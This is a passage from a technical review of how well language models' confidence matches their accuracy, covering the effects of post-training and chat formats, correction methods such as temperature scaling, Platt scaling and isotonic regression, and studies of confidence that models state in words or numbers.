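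The researchers prove that a model is calibrated over meanings exactly when no change of this kind would reduce its loss. They also assume that base models have already made all the improvements that are easy to learn, and propose that these changes are easy to learn when the model can predict, before writing its first token, how likely it is to give each answer. They have proved only weaker versions of these two claims.

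The theory predicts that base models should be calibrated when they answer directly, whether in a word or a sentence. It also predicts that calibration may fail in two cases. One is when a model reasons step by step before answering, because it can't predict beforehand which answer the reasoning will produce. The other is after post-training that uses an objective other than the log loss.

The team ran more than 650 tests on trivia and mathematics questions with models of half a billion to about 70 billion parameters, and sampled 50 answers to each question. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, and the small ones were as well calibrated as the large ones. When base models reasoned first on mathematics problems, they became underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but it often made up only a modest share of the samples.

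A further test supports the proposed mechanism. The researchers trained a small add-on to predict the distribution of a model's answers from the question alone, and the models whose answers it predicted best also had the lowest calibration error. The theory covers only questions similar to the training text, so it does not predict good calibration on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. Kadavath and colleagues nevertheless found their large models well calibrated on TruthfulQA when the prompt listed the options.

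### Base models and post-trained models compared

In 2023 OpenAI compared GPT-4's calibration before and after post-training on part of MMLU, a benchmark of four-option questions from 57 subjects. It used the probabilities of the option letters as confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.007 for the base model and 0.074 after post-training.

Kadavath and colleagues saw a similar change in 2022 in an Anthropic model trained on human preferences, although dividing its logits by 2.5 largely repaired the calibration on three tests. GPT-4 was still much better calibrated than GPT-3.5. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that when GPT-4 gave an answer to a US medical licensing exam question a probability of about 0.96, the answer was right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right 55% of the time.

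These tests did not separate the effect of post-training from that of the chat format that usually comes with it, in which special markers show which text comes from the user and which from the assistant. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) separated the two by testing six open post-trained models on MMLU with and without the chat format, alongside their base versions. The table gives the ECE of the letter probabilities, calculated over all four options instead of only the chosen one.

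| Model | Base | Post-trained, no chat format | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |
| Average | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |

Post-training accounts for 0.131 of the average increase and the chat format for 0.027. The models' probabilities became less reliable even though their accuracy rose from 68% to 73%. The increase ranges from 0.05 in the larger Llama model to 0.36 in the smaller Gemma model.

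Written answers show the same pattern. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five pairs of base and post-trained models on 22,267 factual questions, using length-normalized scores. For Llama 3.1 8B, ECE rose from 0.018 to 0.262 after post-training, and the number of wrong answers with a score of at least 0.95 rose from 38 to 596. Part of the rise in ECE comes from a drop in accuracy from 55% to 46%. Post-training may also make a model settle on one way of phrasing its answers, which would raise the score without increasing the model's confidence in the facts.

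Removing the chat format reduced the number of confident errors, but the three models tested this way still made between 4 and 14 times as many as their base models. The exact multiples are uncertain because the increase for Qwen3 8B with the chat format is 35-fold in the main results but 10-fold in this second experiment.

*BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared a base model with its post-trained version by having both score the same text. The base model was given the post-trained model's answers, and its confidence was the average probability it assigned to their tokens. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, this gave an ECE of 0.031, compared with 0.173 for the post-trained model's own probabilities. On Natural Questions, which consists of real search queries, the ECEs were 0.246 and 0.453. The base model was better calibrated on both datasets, but its low error on TriviaQA didn't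 carry over to Natural Questions.

Some post-trained models give probabilities so close to 1 that the differences in confidence between answers disappear. On MMLU, *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) recorded a confidence of exactly 1.0 on 45.7% of questions for OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini and on 22.7% for GPT-4o, both from 2024. Rescaling cannot rank these answers because they all have the same confidence.

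### Confidence in a model's own answers

The chat format also affects how a model judges an answer, because the markers show who gave it. Kadavath and colleagues noted in 2022 that their models had no explicit way to tell their own text from someone else's. To measure the effect, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed the same answer in either the assistant's message or the user's, then asked the model how likely it was to be correct. They measured confidence using P(True), a stated percentage, and a choice among seven phrases from "very low" to "very high".

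All six models were more confident when the answer was presented as their own. On MMLU, the average difference was 0.16 for P(True), 0.18 for percentages and 0.27 for phrases. The pattern also held on GSM8K (school mathematics problems), on TruthfulQA, and on MMLU questions without listed options. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed it as well, with a difference of 0.08 for P(True).

In the main MMLU test, the researchers put each of the four options in the assistant's message in turn, so the model hadn't chosen the answers labelled as its own, and three out of four were wrong. The result therefore shows that the label alone raises confidence. Sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users, should have had the opposite effect and made them more confident in the user's answers.

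Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest attributing a model's answer to the user when asking the model how confident it is in that answer. On MMLU, this reduced the average ECE of P(True) from 0.288 to 0.190, about halfway to the base models' 0.096. Since only one option in four was right and the models were overconfident, anything that lowered confidence uniformly would have reduced the ECE. The improvement alone therefore doesn't show that the models got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

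The researchers suggest that the bias arises because a model treats having given an answer as a sign that it must have been sure of the answer, but they did not test this explanation.

### Proposed causes of overconfidence after post-training

The leading explanation is that much of post-training replaces the log loss with an objective that rewards certainty. Suppose that on many similar questions answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%, and each right answer earns one point. A model that answers A with probability p earns on average

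0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p

Expected reward is highest at p = 1, so reinforcement learning pushes the model toward always giving A, although A is right only 60% of the time. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse responses, has a similar effect. Its loss keeps falling as the better response becomes more probable relative to the worse one, however large the gap already is.

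The clearest support comes from models that share a starting point. Nakkiran and colleagues compared the base model Mistral 7B with a version trained on example responses using the log loss and a version that also went through DPO. Only the DPO version was badly calibrated. Huang and colleagues changed DPO so that the gap could not grow without limit. In Mistral 7B, this produced up to 35% fewer confident errors than ordinary DPO. The growing gap therefore seems to be a cause, but most of the confident errors remained.

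Xie and colleagues also argue that reward-based training causes overconfidence, but their experiment is a weak test of the claim because they started from Qwen3 4B, which had already been through reinforcement learning. Its average ECE was 0.163. More reinforcement learning reduced this to 0.135, DPO to 0.117, and training on example answers to 0.034. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) likewise began with an overconfident model, which stayed overconfident after reinforcement learning and improved after training on examples. Both experiments show that the log loss can repair calibration, but they don't show that reward-based training damages a model that was calibrated to begin with.

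Training on examples doesn't always improve calibration. Tan and colleagues found worse calibration after every stage of post-training, including training on examples, in Olmo 2, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage. The choice of examples may explain why this result differs from that of Xie and colleagues. They trained on the same seven tasks they tested, so the model could learn how often it was right on such questions. The examples used to make a general assistant are mostly confident answers to other kinds of questions.

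Another proposed cause is bias in reward models, the networks that score responses during reinforcement learning. In experiments, they gave higher scores to responses that expressed high confidence, whether or not the content was good. This could explain why language models state high percentages, but it does little to explain the probabilities they assign to option letters. Xiao, Hou and colleagues, in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, blame "preference collapse", in which a model concentrates on preferred answers and neglects alternatives that may also be right. They found poor calibration across several models and methods of preference training, which fits their account but would also fit the simpler explanation of reward model bias.

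*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) repeats Kalai and colleagues' argument that benchmarks reward guessing over abstaining. That incentive doesn't explain high token probabilities, since a model could guess every time and still assign its guesses a low probability.

Post-training may also preserve part of a model's internal representation of uncertainty. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) identified activation patterns in base models that correspond to confidence, and used them to raise and lower the stated confidence of the post-trained versions. The patterns therefore still affect the model's output after post-training, and the model may be overconfident partly because it fails to use them when it writes its answer. The experiment concerned stated confidence, so it is only indirect evidence about token probabilities.

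## Temperature scaling and other corrections applied after training

Post-training usually makes a model overconfident, but a developer can often correct this without changing the model. The developer uses a set of labelled questions, called the calibration set, to fit a formula that brings confidence closer to accuracy, then applies the formula to later answers. The most widely used formula has only one adjustable number.

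### How temperature scaling works

Guo and colleagues proposed temperature scaling for neural network classifiers in 2017. For multiple-choice questions it has three steps:

1. Run the model on the calibration set and save the logits of the answer options.
2. Divide all the logits by the same number T, the temperature, and apply softmax. Choose the T that gives the lowest average log loss, which here is −ln of the probability of the right option.
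3. Divide the logits by that T on every new question.

p(option k) = exp(logit k / T) / sum of exp(logit j / T) over all options

With two options, confidence depends only on the gap between their logits. At T = 1, which leaves confidence unchanged, a gap of 4 gives a confidence of 0.98 and a gap of 2 gives 0.88. At T = 2, the same gaps give 0.88 and 0.73. Temperatures above 1 lower confidence and temperatures below 1 raise it.

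Suppose the gap is 4 on every question in the calibration set and the model gets 88% of them right. The average log loss is 0.50 at T = 1, 0.37 at T = 2 and 0.43 at T = 4. The best value is T = 2, where confidence equals accuracy.

Finding T takes a fraction of a second, because the loss has a single lowest point. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) notes an exception when the model makes no mistakes on the calibration set. The loss then keeps falling as T approaches 0, and the correction makes the model certain of everything. A model can avoid mistakes by luck when the set is small. A simple safeguard is to keep T from going below 1.

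A developer who can see the options' probabilities but not their logits can still apply temperature scaling: raise each probability to the power 1/T, then divide each result by their sum. At T = 2 this means taking square roots. Probabilities of 0.81, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01 become 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, which add up to 1.6, so confidence falls from 0.81 to 0.9 / 1.6 = 0.56.

Guo and colleagues' best-known results come from image classifiers. For one network that sorted images into 100 categories, temperature scaling cut ECE from 0.165 to 0.013. Matrix scaling, which replaces each logit with a weighted sum of all the logits plus a constant, raised the same network's ECE to 0.255 because it had to fit about 10,000 numbers to 5,000 calibration images. Temperature scaling had the lowest ECE of the six methods in ten of the 15 image tests, but in none of the four text tests.

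Temperature is also the name of a setting that controls how varied a language model's generated text is. That setting divides the logits in the same way, but users choose it by hand, without labelled answers, and it affects which tokens the model generates. Calibration temperature affects only the confidence, so a system can generate an answer at one temperature and compute its confidence at another.

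Raising T on a single question with fixed options always spreads the probabilities more evenly. But Mattei and Loureiro show that for text of several tokens, raising the sampling temperature can make the whole text more predictable. This happens when the higher temperature gives more weight to a first token that has only one likely continuation.

### What one number cannot correct

Temperature scaling never changes the chosen answer, because dividing every logit by T leaves the largest one largest. It therefore cannot correct a wrong answer, but unlike matrix scaling, it also cannot turn a right answer into a wrong one. Mattei and Loureiro prove that it is the only correction guaranteed to preserve every answer among those that compute each new logit as a weighted sum of the old ones plus a constant.

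With two options, temperature scaling doesn't change how questions rank by confidence, since a gap of 4 between the logits gives higher confidence than a gap of 2 at any temperature. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) tested this on yes-or-no questions about whether one thing directly causes another. Higher temperatures reduced the ECE of a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model but barely changed its AUROC.

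When questions have more than two options, temperature scaling can change how they rank by confidence. In the earlier example, confidence fell from 0.81 to 0.56. If another question had 0.80 on one option, 0.20 on a second and almost nothing on the rest, the same temperature would lower its confidence only to 0.67, so it would now rank above the first. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) found large differences in how far confidence fell on questions with eleven or more options. The median confidence on these questions was 0.999 before correction, and after temperature scaling the middle 80% of answers ranged from 0.41 to 0.93.

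Temperature scaling uses the same T for every question, so it cannot correct underconfidence on some questions and overconfidence on others. The model that gave every answer a confidence of 0.8 was right on 95% of geography questions and 65% of chemistry questions. On an even mixture of two-option questions from both subjects, the best T is 1, which leaves the model underconfident in geography and overconfident in chemistry.

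### Platt scaling, isotonic regression and Venn-Abers prediction

Temperature scaling also cannot lower confidence in the chosen answer below an equal share, which is 0.5 with two options. Platt scaling, published in 1999, removes this limit by adding a second number:

corrected confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × s + b))), where s = ln(c / (1 − c))

Here c is the original confidence, and a and b are the parameters to fit. With two options, s is the gap between their logits, so setting b to 0 gives temperature scaling with T = 1/a. If a is 0.5 and b is −1, a gap of 4 gives a confidence of 0.73, and a gap of 2 gives 0.50.

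Platt scaling's extra parameter matters most for models that are confident and usually wrong. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) corrected the confidence that small models stated in words or numbers. Gemma 3 1B stated confidences near 1 on ARC, a set of school science questions, but its accuracy was close to chance. Its ECE was 0.687 before correction, 0.262 after temperature scaling and 0.030 after Platt scaling.

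A large drop in ECE may still leave a user with few answers to rely on. In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) asked four models about US court cases and applied Platt scaling to their confidence. The ECE of Meta's Llama 2 fell from 0.421 to 0.035, but only because the scaling put all its confidence scores below 0.3. These low scores were accurate because the model was usually wrong, but no answer scored high enough for a lawyer to rely on it.

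The correction's parameters must also come from the model's own results. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) took the parameter a = √3 from earlier work, on the theory that language models' forecasts stay too close to 0.5. The forecasts' Brier score got slightly worse, rising from 0.152 to 0.154.

Isotonic regression finds the step function that best fits the outcomes. The only condition is that a higher original confidence never gets a lower corrected one. Suppose equal numbers of answers have confidences of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and their accuracies are 0.50, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.90. Accuracy falls between the second and third groups, so the method merges them and corrects both confidences to their average accuracy, 0.65.

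In the tests on small models' stated confidence, isotonic regression merged an average of 20.2 distinct levels into 5.3, and sometimes into one. This leaves developers fewer places to set a threshold. Platt scaling kept all the levels.

Isotonic regression can also return a confidence of exactly 1 if every calibration-set answer in its top step happened to be right. *Beyond ECE* (2026) measured the effect on XGBoost, a decision-tree method rather than a language model. By its measure of risky overconfidence, 6 of 15 datasets were risky before correction, 11 after isotonic regression and 3 after Platt scaling.

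*Calibration Meets Reality* (2025) explains that Platt scaling needs less data if its S-shaped curve suits the model, while isotonic regression can fit any rising curve but overfits small calibration sets. On mathematics questions, *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) found that 50 labelled examples were enough to reduce calibration error substantially, and that isotonic regression often gave the largest reductions.

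The choice between Platt scaling and isotonic regression matters less with more data. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) used more data, and replacing Platt scaling with isotonic regression changed ECE by only 0.01 to 0.03. Temperature scaling was generally ineffective in that study.

Venn-Abers prediction uses isotonic regression but also indicates how far to trust the result. For a yes-or-no question, it adds the new question to the calibration set twice, once as if the true answer were "no" and once as if it were "yes", and fits a separate step function each time. The two fits give two probabilities of "yes", p0 and p1. One of them is calibrated, provided that the new question comes from the same source as the calibration set, but nobody can tell which. A standard formula combines them:

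p = p1 / (1 − p0 + p1)

If p0 is 0.70 and p1 is 0.76, the combined probability is 0.72. If p0 is 0.50 and p1 is 0.80, the combined probability is 0.62, and the wide gap between them indicates that the calibration set contains too few similar cases for a precise estimate.

*Calibrated Large Language Models for Binary Question Answering* (Giovannotti and Gammerman, 2024) tested Venn-Abers prediction on the 2023 model Llama 2 7B, using about 2,500 yes-or-no questions for calibration and 10,156 for testing. Venn-Abers prediction had a low ECE at almost every temperature tried. The uncorrected probabilities were well calibrated only near certain temperatures, about 1.8 for one way of computing them and about 33 for another.

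This comparison somewhat exaggerates the advantage because it includes bad temperatures, while temperature scaling would use only the fitted one. Giovannotti and Gammerman also note that their calibration set, a quarter the size of the test set, may be too large for some uses. They did not establish how small it could be.

### Temperatures that vary by task or token

Some methods keep the temperature formula but use a small network to predict T. *Thermometer* (2024) trains this network on labelled questions from several tasks. The network predicts a temperature for each question from the language model's internal features, and the average over a task's questions is used for the whole task. Applying the method to a new task therefore requires example questions but no answers. It assumes that the new task is similar enough to the training tasks for the network to estimate how overconfident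 the model will be.

*Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (2024) predicts a separate temperature for each token. This can change how questions rank by confidence, even when each has only two options. If a question with a gap of 4 between its two logits gets T = 4 and one with a gap of 2 gets T = 1, their confidences become 0.73 and 0.88.

Predicting a single number per token also avoids the ten billion weights that matrix scaling would need with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. But this method learns from example responses, so it calibrates the probabilities of individual tokens, not the probability that a whole answer is correct.

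### Corrections that use the base model

Base models are often better calibrated than their post-trained versions, so their probabilities can replace labelled answers when fitting a temperature. DACA, a 2025 method that Tan and colleagues used as a comparison, does this for multiple-choice questions. It takes the questions on which the base and post-trained models choose the same option, and finds the temperature that brings the post-trained model's probabilities closest to the base model's.

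Tan and colleagues' own method, BaseCal, also works for written answers. In its simpler version, the base model scores the post-trained model's answer. Running a second model takes a lot of compute, so the other version estimates the base model's final activations from the post-trained model's, using a small linear function trained on both models' activations for the same text. The base model's output layer then turns these estimates into probabilities. The post-trained model still writes its answer in the usual way.

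The tests covered three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on five sets of questions. The average ECE over the 15 combinations was:

| Confidence | Labels needed | Average ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Post-trained model's own probabilities | No | 0.370 |
| BaseCal, linear function | No | 0.186 |
| BaseCal, full base model | No | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | Yes | 0.087 |

BaseCal removed more than half the calibration error without using any labels. Temperature scaling, which used labels, did considerably better except on MMLU, where BaseCal with the full base model had a lower ECE for two of the three models. For Qwen2.5 7B, the ECE was 0.039 with BaseCal and 0.226 with temperature scaling.

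Tan and colleagues also fitted each method on one set of factual questions and tested it on another. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average ECE of temperature scaling rose by 0.089, while BaseCal's was practically unchanged. This stability is a strength of BaseCal, as they say, but temperature scaling started from a much lower error. Even after the increase, its average ECE was at most about 0.18, compared with about 0.20 for the linear version of BaseCal.

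### Temperature scaling compared with retraining

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* that no single temperature suits every kind of question, and retrain the model instead. Their bilevel method, CALM, places one optimization problem inside another. The inner problem trains the model on example answers, using a log loss with a separate temperature and offset for each token in the vocabulary. The outer problem adjusts those temperatures and offsets to increase the entropy of the model's predictions on other questions. The outer problem needs no labels because it only counters overconfidence, and the inner problem keeps the model from becoming unsure of everything.

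The researchers tested four post-trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions from MMLU and three similar benchmarks. In the in-domain test, the fitting data came from the same benchmarks. In the out-of-domain test, it came from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions with written responses, so both the type of task and the subject changed. The table gives ECE.

| Model | Out-of-domain: no correction | Out-of-domain: temperature scaling | Out-of-domain: CALM | In-domain: temperature scaling | In-domain: CALM |
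|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.105 | 0.022 | 0.175 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.038 | 0.029 | 0.038 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.088 | 0.059 | 0.086 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.082 | 0.056 | 0.253 |

In domain, temperature scaling beat CALM on all four models, so a developer who has labelled questions from the target domain has little reason to retrain the model to improve calibration. Out of domain, CALM beat temperature scaling on three of the four models, and temperature scaling made two of them worse than no correction.

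Retraining can also lower accuracy, which temperature scaling leaves unchanged. CALM reduced Mistral's out-of-domain accuracy from 59.8% to 51.6%, and the results for Mistral and Llama varied noticeably between training runs. In Jin and colleagues' results, two other retraining methods raised in-domain accuracy on all four models, and by more than CALM did, although the paper describes CALM as the only method that raised it on all four.

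A temperature can sometimes carry over between tasks. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues largely corrected the calibration of their post-trained model by using the same temperature, T = 2.5, on every test. Their tests differ from those of Jin and colleagues in too many ways to show why a single temperature worked in one case and not in the other.

### Questions on which people disagree

All the methods so far that use labelled data assume that each question has one right answer. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) examines questions that don't. Its language tests used ChaosNLI, in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. If 60 people say "follows" and 40 say "neither", "follows" is usually recorded as the only right answer. By the usual definition of calibration, a model that always predicts the majority's choice should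 then have a confidence of 1, even when 40% of people disagree with it, as in this example.

Dogah fitted one temperature to single labels and another to the full range of human judgments, then scored both on other examples by the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the shares of people who chose each option. The temperature fitted to single labels did worse in all nine model-dataset combinations. Its error was higher by 0.045 to 0.134 in the six language tests, but by only 0.002 to 0.003 in the three image tests, where people seldom disagreed. In the language tests, the temperature fitted to human judgments was roughly two to three and a half times higher than the one fitted to single labels. The gaps in error were similar with isotonic regression.

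Some difference was to be expected, because the second temperature was fitted to the same kind of target that the test used. It was also fitted on ChaosNLI itself, while the first was fitted on ordinary examples, so part of the gap may reflect ChaosNLI's harder questions. The language models were versions of BERT with 66 to 340 million parameters, far smaller than current chatbots, and Dogah makes no claim about larger models. On half of the language tests, the models were right only 50% to 53% of the time.

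### What a developer needs

Temperature scaling requires the logits or probabilities of all the answer options, so it cannot work with a service that returns only text. Dahl and colleagues faced this problem in 2024 with GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, so they sampled ten answers to each question and used the share that matched the model's main answer as the confidence estimate. Platt scaling and isotonic regression can correct such estimates, or a model's stated confidence, because they need only one number per answer. BaseCal needs the internal parameters of both the base and post-trained models, so it cannot be used with closed models such as GPT-4.

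The methods that use labels also need calibration questions similar to the ones the system will receive, because the correction is fitted to the model's accuracy on the calibration set. An insurer that sorts claims into fixed categories can meet this requirement by having staff check a random sample each month, though it would have to refit the correction whenever it changed the model or the prompt. A general chatbot has no stable supply of similar questions, and many of its users ask for advice, drafts or plans that nobody can mark simply right or wrong.

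## Confidence that the model states in words or numbers

A developer can ask a model to state its confidence even when the service returns only text. Researchers call this verbalized or verbal confidence. Researchers and developers adopted it quickly because it needs no access to logits and usually only one response. It is also convenient for reasoning models. Their reasoning usually names the answer before they write the final response, so the answer's token probabilities are often close to 1 whether or not the answer is right.

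### Ways of asking

In the simplest prompt, a developer asks the model for its best guess and the probability, from 0 to 1, that the guess is correct. The developer can also ask for the answer first and its probability in a later prompt. Other options are to have the model reason before it gives the number, or choose a phrase such as "likely" or "almost certain" instead.

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, converted phrases such as "likely" to numbers in two ways. The first used a survey in which 123 people said what probability each phrase suggested to them. The second used the model's accuracy on labelled questions, so if its "likely" answers were right 64% of the time, "likely" would count as 0.64. This second method is a form of recalibration and needs a calibration set.

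Tian and colleagues also asked models for several guesses, each with its own probability, and kept the guess with the highest one. In an invented example, a model gives a single guess a probability of 0.9 but, when asked for four guesses, gives them 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. The idea comes from psychology research showing that people become less overconfident after considering how they might be wrong.

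### Early results, from 2022 to 2024

In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) were the first to show that a language model could state calibrated confidence in its own answers. They trained GPT-3 to answer arithmetic questions and follow each answer with a confidence level such as "90%" or "high". The stated levels matched accuracy well and remained moderately calibrated on kinds of questions that were not in the training data.

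Tian and colleagues tested whether post-trained chatbots could state calibrated confidence without special training. They gave ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B questions on trivia (TriviaQA), school science (SciQ) and common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). Their best-known conclusion is that stated confidence is usually better calibrated than the model's own probabilities. But most of these services did not provide token probabilities, so the researchers substituted self-consistency, estimating the probabilities by asking each question ten times and taking the share of replies that gave the most common answer.

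The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) for ChatGPT, the model on which Tian and colleagues tried the most prompts. They describe their ECE as an average of squared gaps between confidence and accuracy, so these values are best compared only with each other.

| Source of confidence | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ten sampled answers | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |
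| One guess, one prompt | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| One guess, two prompts | 0.131 | 0.340 | 0.431 |
| Reasoning and one guess, then a second prompt | 0.110 | 0.323 | 0.419 |
| Four guesses, one prompt | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |
| Phrase, valued by survey | 0.062 | 0.166 | 0.306 |
| Phrase, valued by accuracy on labelled questions | 0.058 | 0.064 | 0.125 |

On SciQ, asking for one guess in one prompt barely improved calibration over sampling, and asking in two prompts made it worse. The large gains came from asking for four guesses or using labelled data. But the four-guess prompt mainly lowered the model's confidence and did not consistently improve its ranking of the answers. Measured by the accuracy of the most confident answers, four guesses did slightly better than one on TriviaQA and SciQ and clearly worse on TruthfulQA.

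Xiong, Hu and colleagues found in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023) that the confidence models stated was usually too high and clustered near the top of the scale. Measuring agreement among sampled answers gave better confidence estimates.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a stated confidence can be better calibrated than another measure and still be overconfident, as ChatGPT's one-guess figure for SciQ probably was. Results also depend on the prompt and the model. ChatGPT's ECE on SciQ ranged from 0.065 to 0.340 depending on the prompt. Claude 1's stated confidence, with one guess, was worse calibrated than its sampled answers on SciQ (0.265 against 0.216), while GPT-4's was slightly better (0.201 against 0.219).

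The conclusion also depends on the metric. Tian and colleagues' main finding is about calibration, where stated confidence mostly did better than sampling. They also measured ranking, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. On that measure, sampling was about as good as stated confidence for ChatGPT and GPT-4 on the two factual tests, and clearly better for Claude 1 and Llama 2. These ranking results could be read as support for Xiong and colleagues.

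### Hard and easy questions

In a more recent study by Michael and colleagues, eleven models stated an average confidence of 88% and got 79% of answers right. The researchers registered their main analyses in advance, which left less room to pick whichever result looked best. For multiple-choice questions, they prompted the models to give up to 100 words of reasoning, then an answer and a probability for every option.

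Overconfidence was greatest on questions that were hard for the particular model. The table compares average stated confidence with accuracy on 86 logic puzzles from the Law School Admission Test and 995 science questions from SciQ.

| Model | Puzzles: stated | Puzzles: right | Science: stated | Science: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 36% | 92% | 97% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 64% | 35% | 87% | 97% |
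| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71% | 45% | 92% | 97% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98% | 97% | 95% | 98% |
| o3 | 82% | 97% | 83% | 98% |

On the puzzles where GPT-4o was overconfident by 50 percentage points, o3 was underconfident by 15 because it solved nearly all of them. Whether a test shows overconfidence therefore depends on the model's ability as well as on how accurately it judges that ability. As models become more capable, their overconfidence on old tests may shrink or reverse even if they get no better at judging themselves.

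The researchers' LifeEval test, in which models predict a person's age at death, avoids this problem because each guess has a known probability of being right. The models were far too confident when a guess had to fall within one year of the actual age, but underconfident when the margin was 20 years, stating 80.5% confidence when the true probability was 92.0%.

The five models sold as reasoning models were much better calibrated on LifeEval than the six others, with an average ECE of 0.037 against 0.150. Their stated confidence also followed the true probability more closely, with an average correlation of 0.94 against 0.48. They also rounded less often, giving a multiple of 5% in 61% of replies, compared with 91% for the other models.

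Some of this advantage may come from memory. The true probabilities come from public US life tables. An automated judge found clear use of specific table values in about 71% of the replies from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in half of o3's. But it found almost no such use in the replies of Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose ECE was still 0.040, so memory can't account for all of the advantage.

Another test showed how much calibration can differ between models of similar ability. The researchers gave each model 1,790 question-and-answer pairs, told it that the answers were its own, and asked for the probability that each was correct. About 52% of the answers were correct. Claude Sonnet 4 gave an average probability of 96% and o3 gave 54%. Their ECEs were 0.45 and 0.02, respectively.

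All eleven models date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since released several generations of stronger ones. The AA-Omniscience hallucination rates cover leading models from late 2026, but they don't measure calibration.

Ghosh and Panday (2026), in *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models*, tested some models from later in 2025 and concluded that the weakest, Kimi K2, was by far the most overconfident. Their data look unsound. Kimi K2 scored 6.6% on a test with four options, where blind guessing would score about 25%, so the software probably misread its answers. Two of the reported standard deviations are also impossible on a scale from 0 to 100. For example, confidence that averages 99.5 can't have a standard deviation above about 7, but the paper reports 16.1.

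### The comparison with token probabilities

Tian and colleagues had to estimate the models' probabilities by sampling, but researchers can read them directly from open models. Kim and Kang, who read the token probabilities of the same answers after different prompts, also compared them with the confidence the models had stated. Their five models had 7 to 9 billion parameters. Averages over the 20 combinations of model and question set were:

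| Confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token probability after the original prompt | 0.308 | 0.757 |

Stated confidence ranked answers better than token probabilities read after the bare question, but worse than token probabilities read after the prompt that had produced the answers. For both ECE and AUROC, the choice of prompt changed which method was better in 8 of the 20 combinations, by more than chance could explain. The effect also appeared in four larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters.

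How researchers grade answers can matter almost as much. Accepting only exact matches lowers measured accuracy. This improves the calibration of token probabilities read after the bare question, which are usually too low, but worsens the calibration of stated confidence, which is already too high. The change in grading alone shifted the difference in ECE between the two methods by 0.181. After the original prompt, both kinds of confidence were too high, and stricter grading worsened the calibration of both about equally, so the difference changed by only 0.005.

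Kim and Kang recommend reading token probabilities in the prompt where the system will use them. For a model that decides whether to give its own answer, that is the prompt that produced the answer, where token probabilities had a higher average AUROC than stated confidence. Their main results don't extend to models that reason before answering. Michael and colleagues compared token probabilities and stated confidence in GPT-4o and two Llama models after brief reasoning and found similar ECEs, slightly lower for stated confidence. They caution that the answer often appears in the reasoning, which inflates its token probability.

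Confidence signals with similar ECEs can also differ in usefulness. In a preregistered test, *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) measured an ECE of 0.036 for stated confidence, 0.043 for agreement among repeated answers and 0.037 for a signal from the model's activations. These differences could be due to chance. But agreement had more than twice the resolution of stated confidence, so it separated right answers from wrong ones much better. The three figures come from partly different sets of questions, which may explain some of the gap.

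### Longer reasoning

In 2023, Tian and colleagues tried three prompts that asked ChatGPT to think step by step before stating its confidence, and none consistently lowered its calibration error. Developers have since trained models to produce long chains of reasoning, and studies of these models disagree on whether the reasoning improves calibration.

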